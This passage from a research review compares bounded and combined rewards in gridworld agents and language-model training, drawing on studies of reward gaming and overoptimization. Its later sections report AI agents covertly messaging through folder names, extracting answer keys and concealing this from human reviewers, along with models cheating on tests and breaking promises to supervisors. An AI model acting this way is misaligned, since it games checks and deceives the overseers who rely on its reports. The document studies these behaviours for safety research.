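Pihlakas (2025; first four versions co-authored with Joel Pyykkö), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, describes related tests for agents that learn from reward. The agents move around a 5×5 grid looking for food, drink and coins, and researchers can switch goals on and off. Pihlakas trained agents with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, including DQN and PPO, for about a million steps in each of 100 trials. For comparison, Pihlakas tested random movement, handwritten rules and, in a single trial per environment, GPT-4o-mini.

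The table gives average scores when the grid layout changes between runs. Pihlakas tried three neural networks for each learning algorithm, and these scores come from the one without convolutional layers.

| Goals | Random | DQN | PPO | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, unbounded | 0.85 | 19.88 | 6.14 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food, set-point | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.28 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
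| Food and drink, set-points | −181.76 | −182.10 | −184.48 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| The same, plus unbounded gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −182.92 | −169.05 | 16.73 |
| The same, plus unbounded silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −182.58 | −167.60 | 16.82 |

The first two rows differ in the shape of a single goal. DQN did almost perfectly when more food was always better, and no better than random movement when the agent had to avoid both too little and too much. The handwritten rules scored well on both tasks, so the second was possible, but the learning agents hadn't learned it. Training and testing DQN on one fixed layout raised its score on this food set-point task only to −72.91.

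The next comparison keeps the set-points and increases the number of needs from one to two. DQN's penalty doubled, from about 91 to about 182, as one would expect if the agent handled each need as badly as before. The result gives no sign that a second bounded goal restrained the agents or made them worse at the first.

GPT-4o-mini could hold one level near its target in *BioBlue* but failed with one set-point in this gridworld, where it also had to find its way to the food and no longer saw its rewards once testing began. Whether an agent can respect a bounded goal evidently depends a lot on what else it has to do at the same time. Agents with these set-points also score points for eating, besides being penalized for deficiency and excess, and you can't tell from the totals whether an agent starved or overate.

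Another of Pihlakas's environments has a single unbounded food goal, but the food grows back more slowly when little is left. An agent that moved at random scored 9.04, compared with 1.03 for DQN, 4.67 for PPO and 0.64 for the handwritten rules. The random agent did less damage to the food supply because it was worse at finding food. Pihlakas explains that it takes some time to find the food for the first time, which lets the food spread across the map. Every agent had the same objective, so neither the shape of the objective nor the number of goals can explain the random agent's advantage.

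### A bounded reward with a reset button

These agents could change their needs only by eating and drinking. Metoyer's agents, which had to unlock a door and reach a goal, could also press a button that reset their needs, and Metoyer could prove how much reward they could collect that way. This makes it easier to separate what the reward encouraged from what the agents learned.

Each agent could relieve its three needs by seeing a new view, picking up an object or changing the state of a door. Every need started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and grew a little at each step. Metoyer defined the agent's drive, D, as the sum of the squares of its needs, so at the start

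D = 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.75.

The reward for a step was the drive before it minus the drive after it. Suppose the drive goes from 0.75 to 0.50, rises to 0.60 as the needs grow, and then falls to 0.10. The rewards add up to

(0.75 − 0.50) + (0.50 − 0.60) + (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65.

This is a telescoping sum, so every value between the first and the last cancels out. The drive can never fall below zero, so the total can never exceed 0.75. The reset button doesn't change this, because pressing it only makes the next value of D zero. Discounting doesn't raise the limit either, because each intermediate value is subtracted when the drive reaches it and added back one step later, slightly discounted.

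An agent that never reached the goal could therefore earn at most 0.75 in total. Reaching the goal after t steps earned a further 1 − 0.9t/640 points, or about 0.98 for a typical shortest route of 17 steps. Needs that grow on the way can lower the agent's score, but it earned at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and completing the task on every layout that Metoyer checked. In a simplified version of the grid with slowly growing needs, the best policy was to press once and then go to the goal, and the button added only 0.012 points to what the agent could earn without it.

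The agents did not find this policy, and only 2 of the 80 runs with the button learned the task. The agents in this first task finished training with total returns of about 0.7, less than half the available return. In a second task, where the agent had to unlock a door and pick up a ball, all 20 runs without the button succeeded and none of the 20 runs with it did.

They pressed the button on between 6% and 27% of steps, and an agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press it on 14%, so it would be misleading to call them addicted to it. Of the 77 runs that reached the goal at least once but ended in failure, only 7 had partly learned the task before getting worse. Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that an almost random agent presses the button often enough to collect nearly all the relief available. The reward for relief would then give it little reason to improve, and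 these frequent small rewards would make the rare reward for reaching the goal harder to learn from.

The bounded reward helped when agents couldn't tamper with it. In one group of runs, 11 of 20 agents learned the task from the goal reward alone. All 20 learned it with the bounded reward added, but only 1 did when the button was added as well. The reward's ceiling and the agents' three needs were the same with and without the button, so the effect of a bounded goal depended on which actions were available to satisfy it.

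### A price on pressing

Metoyer next charged the agents for each press and left the needs and their ceiling unchanged.

| Cost per press | Runs that learned the task | Presses per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0 |

A rough calculation shows why a penalty of 0.1 was enough. Without a penalty, the agents pressed about once every 16 steps. Each need grew by 1/160 per step, so if nothing else relieved the needs in that time, each would reach 0.1 and the drive would be 3 × 0.1² = 0.03. A typical press was therefore worth about 0.03 points, which is more than a penalty of 0.01 but less than one of 0.1.

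Metoyer had expected only about 3 of the 20 runs to succeed with a penalty of 0.1 per press. The agents did learn more slowly with that penalty than with no button, and 7 of the 20 still pressed at least once per episode on average. As with the penalty on extra paperclips, a modest penalty was enough because the benefit of pressing was limited. But designers can penalize pressing the button only if they know it exists.

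### Bounded and unbounded rewards compared

Metoyer compares reward shapes most directly in an experiment on a different kind of gaming, called farming. An agent farms when it repeats a rewarded event that does nothing for the task, such as dropping the key and picking it up again. One group of agents received the bounded reward, without the reset button. Another received a fixed bonus each time a rewarded event happened, with no limit on the total.

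The results depended on a setting called advantage normalization. PPO estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than predicted. With normalization on, PPO rescales the advantages in each small batch of experience to the same spread, so even tiny differences can have a large effect on learning.

| Reward | Normalization | Growth of needs per step | Runs that farmed |
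|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded bonus | off | none | 20 of 20 |
| Bounded | off | 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| Bounded | off | 1/40 | 0 of 20 |
| Bounded | on | 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| Bounded | on | 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
| Bounded | on | 1/40 | 9 of 20 |
| Bounded | on | 1/30 | 18 of 20 |

With normalization off, the ceiling worked as one would hope, and no agent with the bounded reward farmed. Agents with the unbounded bonus picked up the key about 297 times per episode and collected 77 points in bonuses, about a hundred times the most an agent could get from the bounded reward.

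With normalization on, agents also farmed the bounded reward, even though doing so lost them reward, and more of them farmed when needs grew faster. When Metoyer replayed agents trained with a growth rate of 1/20, their relief rewards totaled between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode, because they kept relieving one need while the other two stayed near their maximum. The bound removed the incentive to farm, but under this training setting most agents with fast-growing needs learned to farm anyway. Turning normalization off is not an easy fix, because without it no agent learned the task from the goal reward alone.

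The comparison also involves more than a ceiling, because the bounded reward includes needs that refill and can become negative. A simpler bounded reward, which gave reward for each event only once per episode, produced no farming, and all 20 runs learned the task. In the second task, no run with the bounded reward ended in farming at any growth rate, with normalization on or off.

Another of Metoyer's comparisons doesn't isolate the effect of the number of objectives. Agents whose only need was to see new views learned the task in none of 20 runs when the need grew by 1/160 per step, while agents with all three needs learned it in 20 of 20. The two extra needs rewarded the agent for picking things up and opening doors, which are steps in the task, and Metoyer concludes that the advantage came mainly from these built-in subgoals. Three needs unrelated to the task might not have helped at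 all. Metoyer also gave the single need a larger weight, so the strength of the reward differed too.

These results come from two small tasks and essentially one configuration of one algorithm. Metoyer recorded 23 predictions before the four main rounds of experiments, and 9 were wrong, including one that agents would farm in the second task. Forecasts of how other agents will respond to a bounded reward should probably allow for a similar error rate.

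### The experiment still needed

A better test would put all four basic designs in the same world. Pihlakas's gridworlds already include three of them: unbounded food, a set-point for food, and set-points for both food and drink. They lack a design with only two unbounded goals, because the unbounded goals, gold and silver, appear only in an environment that also has set-points for food and drink.

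Suppose researchers build a small factory in which agents can make paperclips and staples from the same wire. The first agent's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and the second's is to make exactly four. The third agent's goal is to make as many paperclips and staples as possible, and the fourth's is to make exactly four of each. Three conditions should be the same for all four agents.

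First, every agent should get the same information. Each should see both counts and everything else in the factory, and receive feedback in the same format, even if one of its two scores is always zero. Otherwise a second objective could help or hurt just by changing what the agent has to read, as may have happened in *BioBlue*.

The reward scales also need to match, because a count of paperclips can reach hundreds while a set-point score never rises above zero. Researchers can multiply each agent's total score by a positive constant and add another constant, so that all four designs give the same average score for random behaviour and the same average score for the best policy. This doesn't change the ranking of policies within each design. Metoyer similarly matched one bonus to the average return of another under random behaviour.

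Finally, the agents should search equally hard, with the same algorithm, network, amount of training and random seeds. Researchers should run every experiment with advantage normalization on and off, since that setting greatly changed Metoyer's results. They should also keep the factory small enough to calculate the best policy for each design. They can then attribute harm to the objective if the best policy causes it, or to the training if only the trained agents do.

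Each of the six dangers needs its own measurement.

| Danger | Feature of the factory | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Overproduction | More wire than the agent needs | Surplus paperclips and staples |
| Damage to omitted attributes | An orchard that no objective mentions | Trees the agent cuts down |
| Reckless gambles | A machine that usually ruins the wire but occasionally makes thousands of paperclips | How often the agent uses it |
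| Endless pursuit of certainty | Some faulty products and a device for testing them | Tests after the agent has what it needs |
| Power-seeking | A switch that lets a person stop the agent | How often the agent disables it |
| Gaming of the reward | A button that changes the recorded count | How often the agent presses it |

The researchers also have to record whether the agent does its job, because an agent that has learned nothing may leave the orchard alone. To test Byrnes's worry about lazy agents, they could let the agent build a helper that ignores the first agent's limits. Pihlakas plans a similar environment, in which an agent chooses between creating aligned sub-agents and runaway optimizers.

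For any one danger, the main hypotheses predict different results:

| Hypothesis | One unbounded | One bounded | Two unbounded | Two bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several objectives restrain the agent | more harm | more harm | less harm | less harm |
| Bounds restrain the agent | more harm | less harm | more harm | less harm |
| Either is enough | more harm | less harm | less harm | less harm |
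| The agent needs both | more harm | more harm | more harm | less harm |
| Neither matters | same | same | same | same |

Extra runs would test the other candidate causes:

- If diminishing returns are enough to keep an agent from neglecting a goal, two logarithmic objectives should divide the wire about as well as two set-points do.
- If the content of the second objective matters, replacing the staples with an objective for the orchard should save trees, while an extra objective for thumbtacks should not.
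- If pricing effort matters, a small charge for each test should stop the bounded agents from testing forever.
- If the strength of the search matters, harm should increase with further training in all four designs.
- If it matters that the agent receives its scores separately, agents with two scores should behave differently from agents that receive only the sum of those scores.

The researchers would need more runs than is usual in this literature. Pihlakas saw cases in which DQN agents did well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%. At that failure rate, there is a 36% chance that 20 runs will include no failures, and it takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

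## Bound and combine rewards in language-model training

Researchers have also tested bounded and combined rewards in training language models, which are much larger than gridworld agents. In many of these tests, the reward comes from a reward model, a network that scores a response by how much people would probably prefer it.

### How a reward model works

To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and a judgment about which is better. They then fit a score r to every response, so that

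probability that A is preferred to B = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the scores are equal, this probability is 50%. If A is 2 points ahead, it is 88%, and if A is 4 points ahead, it is 98%. Scores have no upper limit, and only differences between responses to the same prompt are meaningful, so 3 points may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another.

The developers then train the language model to maximize

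expected score − β × D,

where D measures how far the model has drifted from its original distribution of responses, as in Marklund and colleagues' formula, and β is the price of drift. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The score is only a proxy for quality, and optimizing it too hard makes the responses worse, a problem researchers call overoptimization. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton demonstrated it in synthetic experiments in 2023. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Gemma2-2B, on the raw scores of a reward model that picked the better of two responses about 70% of the time. The scores kept rising while the responses became twice as long and much worse. After training, the model's length-adjusted win rate against its original version was only 0.1%.

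### A ceiling on one reward

Fu and colleagues' remedy is to compare each response with a reference response from the original model:

reward = σ(r − r_ref).

This saturating reward lies between 0 and 1. It rises fastest when the two responses are equally good, which is roughly the case when training begins. The researchers used PPO to compare it with other methods on about 33,000 training examples. Another language model judged the results, with a score of 50% meaning no improvement on the original.

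| Method | Effect on the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | none | 0.1% |
| Clipping | stays within one standard deviation of its running average | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid | has a ceiling but no floor | 47.6% |
| Averaged reward models | comes from five models merged into one, with no ceiling | 60.7% |
| Min-max | rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | has a ceiling and a floor | 70.8% |

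Clipping sets limits that follow the running average, so its ceiling rises with the scores. A fixed ceiling alone doesn't prevent overoptimization. Fu and colleagues also tried a steeper sigmoid, shifted to the right, with the same ceiling of 1, and the model learned slowly at first and overoptimized later. A ceiling isn't necessary either, since the averaged reward models did well without one.

The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so it doesn't change the ranking of known outcomes. It helps partly because training also penalizes drift, by 0.005 per unit in this experiment. With the raw score, each additional point offsets the penalty for up to 200 units of drift. With the sigmoid, going from 0 to 1 point above the reference offsets the penalty for up to 46 units, but going from 5 to 6 offsets the penalty for less than one. The ceiling restrains the model for the same reason that it restrained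 the agent that paid for each paperclip.

Fu and colleagues emphasize a different explanation. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the total reward, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, an algorithm that has no critic, which supports their explanation. If they are right, some of the benefit comes from better learning rather than from what the objective rewards.

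The benefit also varied between models. Training on raw scores ruined Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, while Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with or without the sigmoid. Even where the sigmoid worked, it barely improved the best version of the model reached during training. It mainly gave developers more time to stop training before quality fell.

### Rare but enormous errors

A penalty on drift can fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous mistakes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy score as true quality plus an error. They call the error heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high expected score with almost no drift and no gain in quality.

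For example, suppose the chance of an error of at least x is 1/x², and the model raises it to 10/x. Its expected score rises by about 10 points, whatever x is. The table compares the drift this requires with the drift required under a light-tailed error, where the chance of an error of at least x is e^(−x).

| Size of error | New chance of the error | Drift, heavy tail | Drift, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
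| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the model behaves exactly as before in 99,999 of 100,000 responses, so the drift penalty barely increases. The extra 10 points come entirely from the one remaining response.

Capping the score of each response prevents a model from raising its average score through a few enormous scoring errors. With a cap of 20, an error of a million counts for at most 20 points. To gain 10 points from errors, the model would need them in about half its responses, which would take 2.3 units of drift. Capping only the average score doesn't help, because a single enormous error can still bring the average up to the cap. Armstrong's satisficer had the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues show that when only the average is capped, every nearly optimal model has about the same true quality as the original.

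The researchers also consider an agent that picks at random among responses whose proxy score passes a threshold, which they suggest as a model of a satisficer. If errors have a much heavier tail than quality and are independent of it, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to what it was with no threshold, because nearly every response that passes a very high threshold passes because of an error.

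How often this happens in practice is unclear. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, using up to 30,000 sampled texts for each test, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts that one of the models would score too highly. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would have required more than 13 units of drift and gained about 0.02 points. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain most of the overoptimization seen so far. A ceiling at 20 also doesn't correct a common error worth 5 points.

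### Several rewards, for one property or for many

One way to use several rewards is to train several reward models on the same preferences and combine their scores. Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that such ensembles reduce overoptimization. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues later found that they do not eliminate it, because the models' errors can be correlated. Suppose each of five reward models has a 10% chance of overrating a certain bad response, and the language model is trained on the lowest of the five scores. The chance that all five overrate the response is 1 in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they share the same fault.

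The merged reward models in Fu and colleagues' table are a later version of this idea. They are good evidence that using more reward models can help even when the reward has no ceiling. But all five measure the same objective, so merging them improves that measurement without adding other objectives.

In 2023, Ted Moskovitz and colleagues combined rewards for different properties and optimized each one only within the range where it was reliable. Their method uses both several objectives and a limit on each, so we can't tell from it which of the two matters. Developers also need to know where each reward stops being reliable, and finding those points required measuring true quality. *IR³* (2026) proposes a related method that splits a learned reward into a clean part and a part that reflects hacking. Training then keeps the expected amount of hacking under a limit, using a penalty that grows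 whenever the model exceeds it. Because the limit applies to an average, it still permits occasional hacking.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that for language models, too, each new objective is one more thing to game.

### Shape and combination as separate steps

The most useful experiments for comparing the two features are by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They first ask how to transform each reward and then how to combine the results. Their transformation is

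u = log σ(r − r_ref).

The transformed reward has a ceiling of 0 and no floor. A response whose original reward is 4 points above the reference gets −0.02, and one 4 points below gets −4.02, so the model gains much more by fixing a bad response than by improving a good one. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock reply like "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was a score that about 85% of the original model's responses would fall below.

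The transformation changes how responses rank when the researchers add two rewards. Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 90% of the time for helpfulness and 90% for harmlessness, and would prefer another 45% of the time for helpfulness and 99% for harmlessness. With raw scores, the two responses tie at 4.4 (2.2 + 2.2 for the first and −0.2 + 4.6 for the second). Adding the transformed scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first and 0.45 for the second. If the two judgments are independent, each product is the probability that the response is good in both ways.

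Wang and colleagues covered all four basic designs by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on helpfulness alone, on harmlessness alone and on both together, with and without the transformation. With a single reward, models trained on the transformed reward beat the original model more often than those trained on the raw reward, at every level of drift. The raw rewards also encouraged models to format answers as lists and to tell people to consult a professional, and the transformation reduced both habits.

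With two rewards, the transformation again did better, and the researchers could partly separate two reasons. They drew up to 191 responses from the original model and returned the one with the highest combined score. This involves no training, so the transformation cannot help by making learning more stable. It would not change which response came first under a single reward, but it does with two because it favours responses that are good in both ways. It did better in this test too. The advantage also appeared in training when drift was low and there was little hacking. At high drift, the raw rewards led to hacking and the gap became much larger.

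Wang and colleagues tried nine weightings of the raw rewards and reported the best, so poorly chosen weights don't explain the difference. The number of objectives doesn't explain it either, because both the raw and transformed designs had two. The experiments provide less evidence about the effect of adding a second reward, because they judged the single-reward models on one property and the two-reward models on both.

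They also found that it matters where the ceiling is set. When they replaced the reference for each prompt with a constant of 0, the transformation did worse than the raw reward. A constant sets the ceiling too low for some prompts, where the model stops improving early, and too high for others, where the ceiling has no effect.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) also varies both features, though all its rewards are bounded. One reward gives 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 otherwise, another gives partial credit, and a third combines partial credit with a reward for correct formatting. The combined reward did best in two of the three training runs described, but partial credit alone scored highest in the longest. These results are weak evidence about restraint because there are so few runs and no measure of harm.

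### Rewards that can only be 0 or 1

Developers now train reasoning and coding models largely on tasks that a program can check. The model typically gets a reward of 1 if its answer passes and 0 if it doesn't. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* explains that the program checks only the end of each attempt, so training reinforces a successful cheat as strongly as honest work.

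Suppose a model cheats on 10% of its attempts. Cheating attempts pass 90% of the time, and honest attempts pass 40% of the time, so cheating accounts for 20% of the passes. If each round of training makes the next round of attempts resemble the passes, the share of attempts that cheat rises to 20%, then 36%, then 56%. Awarding 100 points for a pass instead of 1 would give the same shares. A ceiling on the reward stops the model from collecting extra points on a task it has already passed, but it still rewards passing by any means, including cheating.

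In one recent case, models put great effort into getting scores of this kind. On 26 June 2026, according to Hindustan Times, agents taking OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations found a way into an internal store of code. They had no tool for communicating, so they left messages in the names of empty folders. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Within a day they had worked out how the system generated the answer keys to their tasks. They then spent days building a way to hide what they had learned, in case a human reviewer disqualified them. This resembles the endless pursuit of certainty, since the agents already had the answers and were working to make sure they would count.

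Other evidence suggests that gaming is common but not inevitable. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of coding problems that had no honest solution. Telling it not to cheat reduced the rate to 20%. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes reinforcement learning runs in which the researchers could not produce high rates of hacking. The gap between what a flawed checker accepted and what a secure one accepted grew about a fifth as fast as the reward.

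Developers mostly respond to exploits by repairing the tests. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks during one training run. Some tasks were broken, and others gave away the answer, for example by leaving the solution in the project's history. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a separate agent used to find exploits before training began. The agent found many that the developers had never seen, and the developers kept running it until it could find no more. These repairs improve what the reward measures without changing the number of rewards or their upper limit.

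Developers could also add a penalty for cheating, which amounts to a second objective. But Christiano (2026) warns in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead. Developers can penalize only the cheating they detect, so the penalty also rewards concealment.

### From a bounded reward to a learned goal

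All these limits apply to the reward that developers use in training, but the trained model may pursue something else. In a well-known example, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to run to the right. The reward was limited to one coin, but the goal of running to the right has no built-in stopping point.

A language model may also learn to pursue the approval of its grader, the program that scores its work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model pursuing approval and a model pursuing its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents.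 One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards and what the leaders prefer. If the two copies then behave differently, the difference shows whether the model follows the grader or the leaders.

This test used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Each version had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then reached a point where it needed the tool to finish the task.

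| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend in neutral choices of coding style. The evidence is limited because a model can recognize the test and respond strategically, and because the results describe o3 before any safety training.

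The test shows whose approval a model pursues, but not how much approval would be enough. At least three goals would earn the same pass-or-fail reward in training:

- Pass the present test. This goal is capped, though the model may still work to make passing more certain.
- Pass as many tests as possible. Each test is worth at most 1, but the total has no ceiling.
- Achieve something unrelated, and pass tests so that the developers don't change the model. This goal could have any shape.

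Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds the first of these plausible should take its close relatives seriously too.

The goal a model learns may depend on how varied its training tasks are. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. If 1,000 successful attempts are spread over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced about 10 times, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards could be reinforced all 1,000 times. Raising or lowering the cap on the reward doesn't change this comparison. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common, which researchers can use to test such arguments.

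A learned goal might still turn out to be bounded, which developers could use. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that many unintended goals, including some kinds of reward-seeking, would plausibly take few resources to satisfy. It proposes that developers satisfy these goals as long as they don't catch the AI doing anything dangerous, so that the AI has less to gain from disempowering the developers. This could work for a model that wants to pass the present test, but a model that wants to pass as many tests as possible would always have more to gain.
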